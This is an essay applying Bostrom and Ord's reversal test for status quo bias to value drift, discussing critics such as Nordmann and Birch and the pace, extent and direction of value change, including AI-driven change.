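# The reversal test for status quo bias applied to value drift

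## Status quo bias, value drift and the question the test asks

The reversal test checks whether people who prefer things as they are have a reason for it. Bostrom and Ord introduced it in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper in applied ethics about whether raising human intelligence would have good consequences. Someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad must consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think it would, they are in effect claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it, and they owe an explanation. Bostrom and Ord thought the method could in principle work for any quantity that varies continuously. They did not discuss changes in people's values, so applying the test to values extends their argument, and the extra steps need their own defence.

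For example, a retired teacher, Ruth, has watched opinion shift on marriage, religion and whether schools may cane pupils, and she has come to accept most of it. But she objects to moral views changing faster, so that a change that used to take sixty years takes fifteen. Would she like moral views to change more slowly than they have in her lifetime? Would she like them to stop changing?

She may say yes to slower change. If so, the old pace already bothered her, and she isn't favouring the present, whatever else is wrong with her view. Bostrom and Ord mention Michael Sandel, whose position seems similar. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should stay open to children they did not design, and he also appears to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

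Ruth may want values to stop changing altogether. Vladimir Nesov gives a reason for wanting this in *Value Deathism* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Nesov argues that if future people hold different values, the future will be worse by our values than it could have been, whether the change is sudden or gradual, though gradual change is easier to excuse. Anyone who believes this should dislike the pace Ruth grew up with as well as the faster one.

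Someone like Ruth would probably answer no to both. Slower change would have kept the cane in schools for another generation, and a freeze would have kept it for good. But then she is saying that the pace she happened to live through is better than either a faster or a slower one. The US President's Council on Bioethics once took a similar position on the length of human life. Its report on biotechnology raised worries about much longer lives, then added that the council would not favour reducing the average lifespan and did not regard the present average as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council noticed the question but did not pursue it.

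Ruth may have a good answer. Perhaps people can rethink only so much in one lifetime, and the pace she knew was close to that limit. Or she may say that she objects to which values change and how, rather than to the speed. That would explain both refusals, though she would then have to say which changes she means. If she has no answer, it is reasonable to suspect that she likes the pace because she is used to it.

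The size of the change also matters. Bostrom and Ord remark in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to have a best point somewhere inside it. If Ruth rejects both a fourfold speed-up and a freeze, she need only believe that the best pace lies somewhere between zero and four times the old one, which gives little reason to suspect bias. If she also rejects a pace one tenth faster and a pace one tenth slower, her claim is much more precise, so these small changes test her better than a freeze does, even though the freeze is more vivid.

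### Two definitions of status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo", so a preference counts as bias only if it is a mistake. They concede that some attachment to what we already have is not a mistake. For example, students who receive a mug and then decline to swap it for chocolate may have grown fond of the mug. But Bostrom and Ord are concerned with ethical judgments about consequences, where fondness justifies much less. Ruth claims that a faster pace would be worse overall. People's feelings about the pace, including her own, are among the consequences she has to weigh, and she can misjudge how strong those feelings would be.

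Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines the bias as a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo. This definition does not require the bias to be a mistake. "Because" describes what moves a person, though it need not be the only thing that moves them, and they need not be aware of it. On this account, good evidence for the bias is that the preference would vanish if the person learned that what they preferred was not the status quo.

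To test Ruth's preference, suppose a historian convinces her that moral opinion in her lifetime moved twice as fast as she remembers. If she then decides that twice as fast is about right, her preference depended on the status quo, but if she says that opinion must have been moving too fast all along, it didn't.

Nebel argues that preferences of this kind are sometimes fully rational, drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. In Nebel's sense, then, Ruth could have status quo bias and be right, which would be a contradiction in Bostrom and Ord's sense. The difference is partly a choice of words, as Nebel acknowledges, but it also reflects a real disagreement over what can justify a preference for the present. A critic who accuses Ruth of status quo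 bias means that she has made an error, so the accusation relies on Bostrom and Ord's sense. Nebel also cautions that failing the reversal test is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the bias, so it is only fallible evidence of it.

### Value drift, and changes of opinion that are not drift

Value drift is change over time in what a population or an agent ultimately cares about, whatever the cause and whether or not the change is an improvement. The word "drift" makes it sound aimless, and some writers use it only for changes they regret. Ammann (2023) points out in *Premise one* that expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, treats an agent's values as fixed, so any change in them counts as undesirable or as a failure of rationality. A neutral definition suits the reversal test better, because there would be no point in asking Ruth how much drift she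 wants if drift were bad by definition.

The term "value drift" covers single agents as well as whole societies. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated societies of AI agents, gave each agent a persona with assigned values and let them talk. It counted a persona as having drifted if its position over all its conversations differed from its position in the first two, whether or not the change was an improvement. On the stricter of two scoring rules, 1.9 percent of personas drifted with the steadiest model and 6.4 percent with the least steady.

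Value drift can replace a value, add a new one or refine an existing one. Ammann gives an example of each. A meat-eater comes to believe that animals matter morally and gives up meat. A man who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well. A woman who used to think honesty meant not saying false things now thinks it also rules out misleading people by other means. Someone who dreads having their values replaced may be quite happy to have them refined.

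Much of what looks like drift, however, is a change in instrumental values, the things people value only for what they bring about. Ultimate values, the things people value for their own sake, can stay the same. Lending money at interest is an example. A commenter under Nesov's post observes that his ancestors disapproved of it and guesses that they would have changed their minds if they could have seen how well loans work in a modern economy.

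Suppose one of those ancestors condemned moneylending because she had seen lenders ruin farmers and did not want her neighbours to go hungry. If she saw loans carry farmers through to the harvest, she would drop her objection, but her values would be the same. Now suppose instead that she thought it wrong in itself to profit from a neighbour's need. Evidence that loans help farmers would not change her mind. If her great-grandchildren approve of lending because they no longer mind that sort of profit and would rather be rich, then values have drifted. A survey that measured only whether each generation accepted charging interest would record the same change in both cases.

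The line between a change in values and a change in means is harder to draw than this suggests. In Ammann's example, a person wants a yellow box because they think it contains chocolates, and loses interest on finding it empty. The taste for chocolate hasn't changed. But one can also say that chocolate was only ever a means to tasty food, and tasty food a means to pleasure. Continuing this way, one can find a fixed value behind every change. Ammann objects that such an account can explain anything and so predicts nothing about what a person will come to like. The same reasoning can be applied to lending, since one can always say that both generations just wanted people to live well. Two people can therefore agree on all the historical facts and still disagree about how much drift there has been.

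Another commenter under Nesov's post raises the related problem of whose values "our values" refers to. The phrase might mean the values of modern, educated Westerners, or a core shared by all civilisations so far, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Ruth has seen the views of the people around her change a lot, but the common core may hardly have changed at all.

### Guided change, unguided change and lock-in

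Some value change is guided, meaning that the people who held the older values would endorse it after learning and reflecting more. Change they would still not endorse is unguided.

The ancestor who thought it wrong in itself to profit from a neighbour's need might never have objected to a landlord who charged a poor family rent for a field. If someone had pressed her to say why payment for the use of land is fine and payment for the use of money is not, she might have found no answer that satisfied her and given up her objection. If she would have reasoned this way with more time, her great-grandchildren's tolerance of lending is guided change, even though she died before reaching that view. If she would have kept her view, and the tolerance spread because moneylenders grew rich and paid for the schools, the change is unguided.

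The earlier people are the judges here. The later people's approval proves nothing, because after any drift, even a random one, people judge the past by the values they ended up with, and the change will tend to look to them like progress. "Guided" drift also need not be slow or planned, and it need not be good, since people in a cruel society might think hard about their values and endorse more cruelty.

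In practice it is often difficult to tell which kind of change has occurred. The earlier holders of the values are usually dead, and what they would have concluded may depend on what they read first and who argued with them. Ammann also uses a stricter definition, under which something is genuine value change only if it could have gone another way. Where the outcome was inevitable, she thinks it may be better to say that the person already held the value and was slowly working it out. By that standard, some guided change would not be value change.

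Still, the distinction lets Ruth give a better answer than "neither faster nor slower". She can say that she wants more guided change and less unguided change, and that a single figure for pace lumps them together. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, takes a position much like this one, calling in its abstract for AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy is not quite the same as endorsement on reflection, but a person who held this view could object to both more change and less without especially favoring the present.

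Ruth might accept a ten-year freeze that anyone could call off. Lock-in is much stronger, because a set of values persists for a very long time and is hard to undo. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, defines lock-in by probabilities. A feature of the world is locked in from a certain date if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Values are locked in globally when everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than was once possible, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Forethought is mainly concerned with lock-in that lasts millions of years or more.

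In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord had earlier defined lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids that definition because it requires saying who is supposed to be able to make the change, which is awkward when the beings in question were designed not to want it. Forethought admits that its own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess in place from the settled views of a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. The rash decision cuts off guided change that the thoughtful society may have mostly been through already.

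Stability can be partial. Forethought also considers institutions that would resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Ruth could refuse a freeze and still want an institution like that.

### The parity argument

The test matters to debates about AI because of what might be called the parity argument. The economist Robin Hanson has made it at least twice, in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, an essay about advanced AI, and in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson argues that the fear of powerful successors with values unlike ours applies to any descendants whose values change, including biological ones, so value change caused by AI deserves no more fear than the change human generations already go through. Anyone who accepts human value change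 at its usual pace but opposes AI-driven change because it is faster therefore faces the question put to Ruth.

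## How the reversal test and the double reversal test work

Bostrom and Ord worked out the test on a single example, in which scientists find a cheap and medically safe way to make people more intelligent. They ask whether the long-run consequences would be good overall, leaving aside other moral questions, such as whether parents have any right to engineer their children. The question is hard because nobody can predict what a more intelligent society would do, and people who could predict it might still disagree about how good it would be. People therefore have to rely partly on intuition, so a bias in their intuitions matters a great deal.

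Critics of enhancement had predicted that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Some doubted that enhancement would bring any benefit if everybody had it. Supporters found this puzzling, because almost everyone approves of schools, which also try to make all children better at thinking. They suspected the critics of a bias against anything new, though the critics could just as well accuse them of favouring novelty.

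Bostrom and Ord propose testing for status quo bias by asking about the opposite change. For example, a critic called Martin thinks that a small rise in average intelligence would make the world worse. Like most people in his position, he thinks a small fall would make it worse too. He is treating the present average as a local optimum, a level from which any small change makes things worse, and he needs to give a reason for thinking so.

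Bostrom and Ord add that if people's considered judgments change after they face the question, bias must have affected their earlier judgments. This inference seems hasty, because Martin might change his mind after the question made him think of benefits he had overlooked, such as faster cures for diseases.

### Why the burden of proof shifts

On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence, the line may have several hills. The hilltops are the local optima, and there are usually only a few. Almost everywhere else the line slopes, so a small change in one direction would make the consequences better and a small change in the other would make them worse. If nobody picked the present level for its consequences, it would be a coincidence for that level to be at a hilltop. This is why Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on Martin.

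A made-up example shows how much of a coincidence it would be. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, the present level is 50, and the line has one symmetrical hill whose top is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Moving 5 points up and moving 5 points down would both make things worse only if the top lies between 47.5 and 52.5, which has a 5 percent chance. For moves of 50 points, the top can lie anywhere between 25 and 75, so the chance is 50 percent. This is why the test is weaker for large changes.

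All this assumes that nobody has tuned the setting. If the staff in a shared office have nudged the thermostat up and down for years and settled on 20 degrees, it is no coincidence that both warmer and colder would be worse. The line might also have flat stretches, where a small move makes no difference, or be so jagged that it has peaks everywhere. Martin would meet the burden of proof by making a good case for any of these.

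How strongly should his two refusals count against him if he says nothing more? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work it out. Bostrom and Ord do not put numbers on it, so these are only illustrative. Suppose that, knowing only that Martin opposes a rise in intelligence, we think there is a 0.5 chance that status quo bias explains his opposition. If he is biased, there is a 0.6 chance that he will reject a fall as well. If he is not biased, he will reject both only if he has judged the present level to be a hilltop, and we give that a chance of 0.05. Martin then rejects both:

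P(bias | rejects both) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92

Now suppose there is good reason to think that the present level is about right, as there was with the thermostat. An unbiased person would then reject both changes quite often, so the 0.05 becomes 0.5:

P(bias | rejects both) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

Martin gave the same answers in both cases, but in the second they are almost no evidence of whether he is biased. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially put the chance of bias at 0.2 would raise it to 0.75 in the first case and about 0.23 in the second. If Martin had welcomed a fall in intelligence, the original estimate of 0.5 would have dropped to about 0.30.

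So any real dispute with Martin will mostly be about how often a fair-minded person would reject both changes. The 0.92 is a probability about Martin's motives, so he could be biased and still be right that a rise in intelligence would turn out badly. Nebel would add that this kind of bias is sometimes rational.

### Four replies on Martin's behalf

Bostrom and Ord consider four replies Martin might make. They think each could succeed for some other parameter, but that all four fail for intelligence.

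Martin could say that evolution has already produced the best level. This is a good reply about the size of the human heart relative to the body. Natural selection would have weeded out ratios that were much too large or too small, so anyone who thinks the average ratio is wrong needs to show it. But the reply works only if the trait has the same function and drawbacks today as it did in the Pleistocene, and if evolution had enough time to reach the best level. What helped our ancestors reproduce must also make people's lives go well now.

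Intelligence doesn't meet these conditions. Life on the savanna required no reading or arithmetic. A larger brain used up scarce food, and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Most people in rich countries now have plenty to eat, and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also favours traits that leave the most descendants, which may include a talent for cheating or cruelty.

Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends status quo bias on evolutionary grounds, suggesting that inborn inclinations like this one probably still have some adaptive value. That might make caution a sensible habit overall, but it wouldn't show that the present level of intelligence is best. A habit that helped our ancestors reproduce also need not lead to good ethical judgments about a new technology.

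Martin could reply next that the change itself would be too disruptive, whatever the merits of the new level. Many Americans might agree that the metric system is better than their own and still not want to switch. Someone who argues this way can oppose a change in either direction without claiming that the present setting is best. A rise in intelligence would be disruptive too, since schools would have to rewrite their curricula, some games would become too easy, and children might outstrip their parents. Bostrom and Ord answer that the disruption would happen once while the benefits would be permanent, and that schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. But they admit that nobody could add up every harm and benefit. People would have to estimate the balance by intuition, and their bias could affect the estimate.

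Martin might also argue that a higher level of intelligence would perhaps be slightly better, but a mistake could be terrible, so it would be prudent to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse, because the results could also be much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humour or science. The example is less neutral than it looks, because the people judging the change are products of it and already value what it brought. Bostrom and Ord's better answer is that leaving intelligence alone is risky too. More intelligent people might stop a pandemic, or notice a threat to civilisation that nobody has yet understood.

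The last reply appeals to a person-affecting ethics, which aims to benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do, so there may be no moral reason to create more intelligent people in place of less intelligent ones. Bostrom and Ord answer that people alive now could still benefit from a cleverer younger generation that found cures and looked after them in old age. Existing people could also take the enhancement themselves. Nobody thinks it would be harmless to eat lead paint and become a little less intelligent, so it would be odd if becoming a little more intelligent did them no good. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person they were before. But children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think growing up is bad for them.

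### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly to deal with transition costs. In their example, a chemical gets into a town's only water supply and can't be removed. It will cause mild brain damage in everyone who drinks the water. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, so the townspeople should surely take it.

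Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If the townspeople do nothing, their brains will slowly recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poison came. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent this by pouring poison back into the water or having surgery to keep their intelligence where it is. If the townspeople leave the water alone, they end up as they would have if they had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so if the result is good in one case, it should be good in the other.

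In general form, the test has four steps:

1. Someone thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad.
2. Imagine that a natural factor is about to push the parameter in one direction. Would it be good to offset the push, so that the level stays the same?
3. If so, imagine a later time when the factor is about to vanish. Would it be good to undo the offset, so that the level stays the same again?
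4. If not, there is a strong case, though not a conclusive one, for making the original intervention even if the natural factor never appears.

The method uses an ambiguity in the phrase "status quo", which can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Keeping intelligence at its present level requires action both when the poison arrives and when it leaves, but when it leaves, most people would rather not intervene. If Martin agrees with them, he can't think that the old level of intelligence was especially good.

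Bostrom and Ord give a similar case about length of life. Suppose a treatment for ageing had protected people against a hazard that would have shortened their lives, and the hazard then went away. Would anyone recommend heavy smoking to keep lifespans from rising?

Enhancing people in the poisoned town may differ from enhancing people who were never poisoned. One possible difference is that the townspeople have had years to get used to the therapy, so they would feel less discomfort about living with its effects. Bostrom and Ord think this difference is too small to decide the matter. Another is that enhancing healthy people would set a precedent for enhancing them further. In reply, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, so that intelligence ends up far higher than it is today. They ask at which point the townspeople should have refused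 the therapy or kept the poison.

They also claim that anyone who answers the question at step 3 has already taken account of evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics, because the answer is an overall judgment. This is only partly true. By the time the poison leaves, the townspeople have paid for the therapy and know that it works. They took it to avoid brain damage, which justified a risk that healthy people might not want to take. Undoing the therapy would also mean poisoning people or operating on their brains, which the townspeople have reason to refuse whatever they think of higher intelligence. The double test is therefore good evidence about whether Martin objects to the higher level itself, but much weaker evidence about whether healthy people should take the therapy to reach it.

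Christian Weidemann (2009) makes a related complaint in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics*. Weidemann grants that the double test is sometimes useful but thinks it can confuse the issue, since for many proposed enhancements the practical question is whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. That seems right, and Martin can't learn what it would cost to redesign the schools from a story about a poisoned town. The best reply is that the story can still narrow the dispute. If Martin would let the poison disappear, he has conceded that a more intelligent population would not be bad, and he and his opponents can move on to estimating the costs.

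A simpler method, which is easy to confuse with these two, is to swap the status quo and the alternative. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, gives the example of someone deciding whether to move to a new city. She imagines that she already lives there and considers whether she would move to the city where she actually lives. She is still comparing the same two options, whereas the reversal test requires Martin to consider a third, a level of intelligence below the present one.

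### Where a preference for the present survives

Neither test always favours change. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people of the present height, and everyone being taller has no obvious benefit, so the transition costs could justify leaving height alone. The double reversal test gives the same result. If average height were about to fall, people might have reason to prevent this with growth hormone, and if the cause later went away, they might have reason to stop taking the hormone. In both cases, it would be sensible to keep average height where it was.

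Equality raises a different difficulty. Suppose only rich people could afford to become more intelligent. A critic might oppose this because it would widen the gap between rich and poor. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the critic would then want the rich to suffer slight brain damage. If not, the critic needs to explain why. But the method fails for people whose welfare is average, because society becomes less equal whether their lives get better or worse. Their current welfare really is a local optimum for equality, so a critic can oppose changing it in either direction without status quo bias.

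The case of the average person helps answer an objection in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (Birch 2008). Bostrom and Ord had quoted an earlier article in which Birch argued that if all parents chose more intelligent children, no child would gain an advantage over the rest. Birch replies that a rise and a fall in intelligence could both be bad, but for different reasons. A rise might threaten equality, for instance, while a fall might threaten justice. Birch thinks the test rests on the mistaken idea that two changes with equally bad results must be the same.

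The test needs no such idea, but different reasons are not enough to meet the burden either. If a small rise in intelligence would cause some loss of equality, a small fall would usually restore about as much. For both changes to be bad overall, the balance of harms and benefits has to change abruptly at the present level, as it does in the case of the average person and equality. Birch mentions another possibility, citing the economist Richard Layard for the claim that losses affect people's happiness twice as much as gains. If any change produced winners and losers in equal measure, the losers' unhappiness would outweigh the winners' happiness whichever way the change went. Bostrom and Ord accept that people's feelings count among the consequences, so Martin could use this reply, but it would lose force over time because people born after the change would have no earlier level to miss.

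Birch also doubts that intelligence forms a single continuous scale. Bostrom and Ord had expected this objection, and say that one can apply the test to narrower abilities such as memory or verbal fluency. Birch's remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that people and societies are always changing, so it makes little sense to treat the present as a fixed point on a scale. If the level of something is already changing, keeping it constant and leaving things alone are different policies, and a person accused of favouring the status quo can fairly ask which one the accuser means.

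Some people pass the test. Bostrom and Ord say that Sandel may be one of them, since he seems to want parents to have less control over their children's traits than they have now. Passing would clear him of the suspicion of status quo bias, but it would not show that he is right. Bostrom and Ord also notice that the tests seem to change fewer minds about economic policy than about human nature, and suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have had more practice thinking about changes to it.

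### Attempts that may backfire

People can only try to reach a higher level of intelligence, and the attempt may fail or do damage. One could reword the test so that it concerns attempts at change, which would mean counting the chance that an attempt will backfire.

For example, Anna has an old piano that is slightly flat, and she knows it would sound better with tighter strings. But she has never tuned a piano, the pins are rusty, and she will probably damage something whichever way she turns them. She therefore rejects any attempt to raise or lower the pitch. Under Bostrom and Ord's wording, she would not count as rejecting both changes, since she agrees that a higher pitch would be better. Under the new wording she does, and the risk of damage gives her a good reason to.

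The new wording also lightens the burden of proof. Martin wouldn't have to show that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, only that trying to change it has more expected harm than expected benefit. This is close to the argument from risk, which Bostrom and Ord already allow. He would still need to show more than that an attempt will probably do harm, because an attempt with a 60 percent chance of making things worse by 1 unit and a 40 percent chance of making them better by 5 gains 1.4 units on average.

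Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes, and that they overlook one way of meeting that burden. Clarke also thinks the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise. Disputes about risk give some support to this last claim. Suppose Martin thinks that tampering with the brain usually goes wrong, and his opponent thinks it is usually safe. Martin will reject attempts both to raise intelligence and to lower it, whether or not he is biased. In the calculation above, the 0.05 would rise to 0.6 and the chance that he is biased would stay at 0.5, so the test cannot detect bias in a case like this.

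The question is still useful. Once Martin has said that his objection is about risk, his opponent can look for evidence of how often such treatments go wrong. His opponent can also check whether Martin is consistent, for example by asking if he objects to pregnant women taking folic acid, which Bostrom and Ord mention as one way people already influence what their children will be like. Martin's fears may also be partly due to bias, since the possible losses from a new technology are often easier to imagine than the gains. The poisoned town is useful here because the therapy has worked there for years. If Martin would let the poison disappear, he is worried about attempting the therapy, and better evidence about its safety might change his mind. No such evidence will satisfy him if he would rather keep the poison.

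### Nordmann's objections

Nordmann (2007) rejects the whole approach in *If and Then*, a critique of ethical debates about technologies that do not yet exist. Nordmann accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice, in which one must either believe that human nature is already as good as it can be or endorse enhancement.

This isn't true of the test in general, since people can reject both changes without thinking the present ideal, as the examples of height and the metric system show. Nordmann has a stronger case about intelligence, where Bostrom and Ord reject all four of the replies they consider. But they give reasons for rejecting each one, so a critic who thinks transition costs or risks are larger than they suppose can still dispute those reasons. Nordmann concedes that the charge of a false choice does not apply straightforwardly to the double test.

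Nordmann also objects to where Bostrom and Ord place the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but Nordmann says Bostrom and Ord require people who decline to prepare for an unknown future to justify themselves. Nordmann compares this to creationists' demand that schools teach their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

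The comparison is unfair to Bostrom and Ord, who make no demands on someone with no opinion about enhancement. Martin thinks that either a rise or a fall in intelligence would make the world worse, and they have given a reason to find that surprising. But Nordmann is right that supporters of a particular treatment need their own evidence that it works, since showing that Martin is biased would not provide it.

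Supporters can be biased too, so in a dispute between Martin and an enthusiast, it would be odd to check only Martin for bias. *Progress bias versus status quo bias* (Hofmann, 2020) argues that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on people's attitudes to new technology, and may not be an especially important cause of irrational decisions. Hofmann uses "progress bias" for the various causes of unwarranted optimism, and proposes a separate test to reduce it.

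Nordmann also objects that a human being is not a collection of parameters that one can improve separately. This objection has some merit. A soup might get worse with either more or less salt, but better with more salt and more lemon together. The current amount of salt is then the best for the soup as it is, even though a better soup is possible. If Martin could show that human intelligence fits our other traits in this way, he would have explained why both raising and lowering it would be bad. He would need to name the particular traits and explain what would go wrong, because saying only that everything is connected would count equally against any change.

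Nordmann's broadest charge is that debates of this kind waste scarce ethical concern on futures that may never arrive. *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) replies that if ethicists avoided every speculative case, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance, and some of the most important work in ethics would have to stop. One of Nordmann's own examples supports the reply. Nordmann counted Bostrom's suggestion that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years among the incredible prospects distracting them from the present in 2007.

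## Applying the test to the pace, extent and direction of value change

Values can change quickly or slowly, by a little or a lot, and towards one set of views or another. The reversal test works on one parameter at a time, so anyone applying it to Ruth has to choose which one she should imagine raising or lowering. Her answers may hold up well for one parameter and badly for another.

People who worry about value drift disagree about what makes it worrying. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases three conversations about AI in which Hanson repeatedly asked whether people objected to the speed of the change, where it would end up, or the kind of change it was. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, chose speed. He thought people could accept each generation changing by 1 percent, even if this eventually led to a very different future. An abrupt takeover would be much more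 worrying, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them. Hanson replied that others had told him they cared only about where the change ended up, not how fast it happened.

### Pace

If we take Aaronson's figure literally and each generation keeps 99 percent of the values of the one before, half of the original values are gone after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. If each generation keeps only 96 percent, the same loss takes 17 generations. So a person who objects only to the pace of change has to accept even very strange values, as long as people take long enough to reach them.

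Aaronson's reason also seems to favour a pace below 1 percent, since people would then have even longer to influence their successors. But he said only that people could accept 1 percent, and someone can think that every pace below some limit is acceptable without thinking that any of them is best. The reversal test challenges people like Ruth, who think that both faster and slower change would be worse, but it doesn't challenge someone who only sets an upper limit.

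The best way to challenge Ruth is to ask about a small change, such as whether she would mind if a shift in moral opinion that used to take sixty years took sixty-six. A complete freeze is a weaker test, partly because it is a much larger change. It would also make every present mistake permanent, and Ruth can reject it for that reason and still have no good reason to reject the extra six years.

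She might say that the pace she knew has worked out well so far, but people have not always lived at that pace. In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt remarks that someone living in the West between about 600 and 1400 would have seen little change in a lifetime. Hanson says that the present rate is nearly unprecedented, so it is little comfort that earlier change turned out all right.

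Other people object to slower change. In *Against Life Extension*, Fukuyama argues that most people's basic outlook is set by early adulthood, so if people lived much longer, new generations would take over more slowly and society would change more slowly too. He thinks technology is speeding up and society has to adapt faster to keep up, which suggests that he might welcome faster social change and so may not be defending the present pace.

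But Fukuyama seems to reject a change in either direction when the parameter is length of life. He opposes much longer lives, yet he counts the longer lives of the past century among the great achievements of medicine. He therefore has to explain why further gains would be different, and his explanation is that the earlier gains came mostly from saving children, while further gains would come from keeping old people alive, often in poor health and with fixed opinions. The same essay can pass the test easily on one parameter and need a substantial argument on another.

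Pace may not be a single quantity. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving, where a safe speed depends on how bumpy the road is and how quickly the driver reacts. For a culture, he thinks the important quantities are how much variety there is, how strongly selection weeds out failures, how fast the environment changes, and how much the culture drifts for internal reasons. A rate of drift that was safe under strong selection might be dangerous under weak selection. Ruth needs to know what would speed up and what would stay the same before she can say whether she wants faster change.

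### An illustration with distances

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Imagine a map on which similar sets of values lie close together. The ideal is the set that Ruth's generation would endorse if they could learn and reflect as much as they liked, and their present values lie 10 units from it. Suppose we measure how bad a set of values is by its squared distance from the ideal, so that doubling the distance makes it four times as bad. Their present values then have a badness of 100.

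Suppose values now move 3 units in a random direction. If they move straight towards the ideal, the distance drops to 7 and the figure falls to 49. If they move straight away from it, the distance grows to 13 and the figure rises to 169. The average of these two figures is 109. A sideways move also gives 109, by Pythagoras' theorem, and so does the average over all directions.

Guided change moves values towards the ideal. The table adds a guided step of 2 units and then speeds up different parts of the change. "Variance" here means the average squared length of the random movement, which is 9 for one step of length 3. Two such steps in unrelated directions partly cancel out, and their combined variance is 18.

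| What happens to values | Calculation | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10² | 100 |
| Random step only | 10² + 9 | 109 |
| Guided step of 2 and random step | 8² + 9 | 73 |
| Same guided step, random variance doubled | 8² + 18 | 82 |
| Guided step and random variance both doubled | 6² + 18 | 54 |

Suppose Ruth objects to a random step. The opposite of a random step is another random step, and she can object to that too without claiming that present values are the best possible. She agrees that better values lie 10 units away, but she has no reason to expect a random step to lead there. Similarly, Anna knows that her piano is flat but expects to damage it whichever way she turns the pins.

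The amount of random change, by contrast, can go down as well as up. If Ruth dislikes the rise from 73 to 82, she should welcome halving the random variance, which would give 68.5. She should also welcome more guided change. Bostrom and Ord suggest that when there are several policy options, one can apply the test to each pair in turn. Here that would mean asking about guided and random change separately, and Ruth has a clear answer to each.

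If both kinds of change speed up together, whether Ruth should object depends on how much of each there is. In the table, doubling both improves the figure from 73 to 54, so an objection to speed as such would be a mistake. Now let *k* be the pace, with 1 as the pace Ruth knew, and let *v* be the random variance at that pace. The expected squared distance is

(10 − 2*k*)² + *vk*

which is lowest when *k* = (40 − *v*) / 8. With *v* at 9, the best pace is nearly four times the old one. If *v* is 40 or more, the best pace is zero, and Ruth ought to want a freeze. The old pace is exactly right only if *v* is 32. This is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence, so Ruth still has to explain why she thinks the pace is right.

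Even then, small changes would hardly matter. With *v* at 32, the old pace gives 96, and a pace one tenth faster or slower gives 96.04. The same is true of any smooth curve, because it is almost flat near its optimum. So if Ruth strongly opposes a slightly faster pace, then besides showing that the old pace was best, she has to show either that the consequences get sharply worse on either side of it or that the change itself would have significant drawbacks.

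These results partly depend on using squared distance. If badness rose in proportion to distance itself, a random step of 3 on a flat map would raise average badness only from 10 to about 10.2. If everything more than 8 units from the ideal were equally worthless, a random step from 10 units away could not do harm and might do good. So someone who thinks present values are already about as bad as they could be has no reason to fear random change.

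Nobody knows how to draw such a map either. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson suggests that people who fear drift imagine a random walk through a space with very many dimensions, and that they value only a small part of that space. Aaronson replies that he does not know how likely each point in the space is supposed to be. He thinks the important question is which values the AI systems we actually build are likely to have. His reply also applies to the map, because we can't tell from the word "random" how far a change is likely to go or in which directions.

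### Extent

Extent is how far values end up from where they are now. Ruth can imagine values 5 or 15 units from today's, but not minus 5, because distance can't be negative. If she thinks that any distance from present values is bad, she has no opposite change to consider. Bostrom and Ord found the same difficulty with people of average welfare, for whom any gain or loss makes society less equal.

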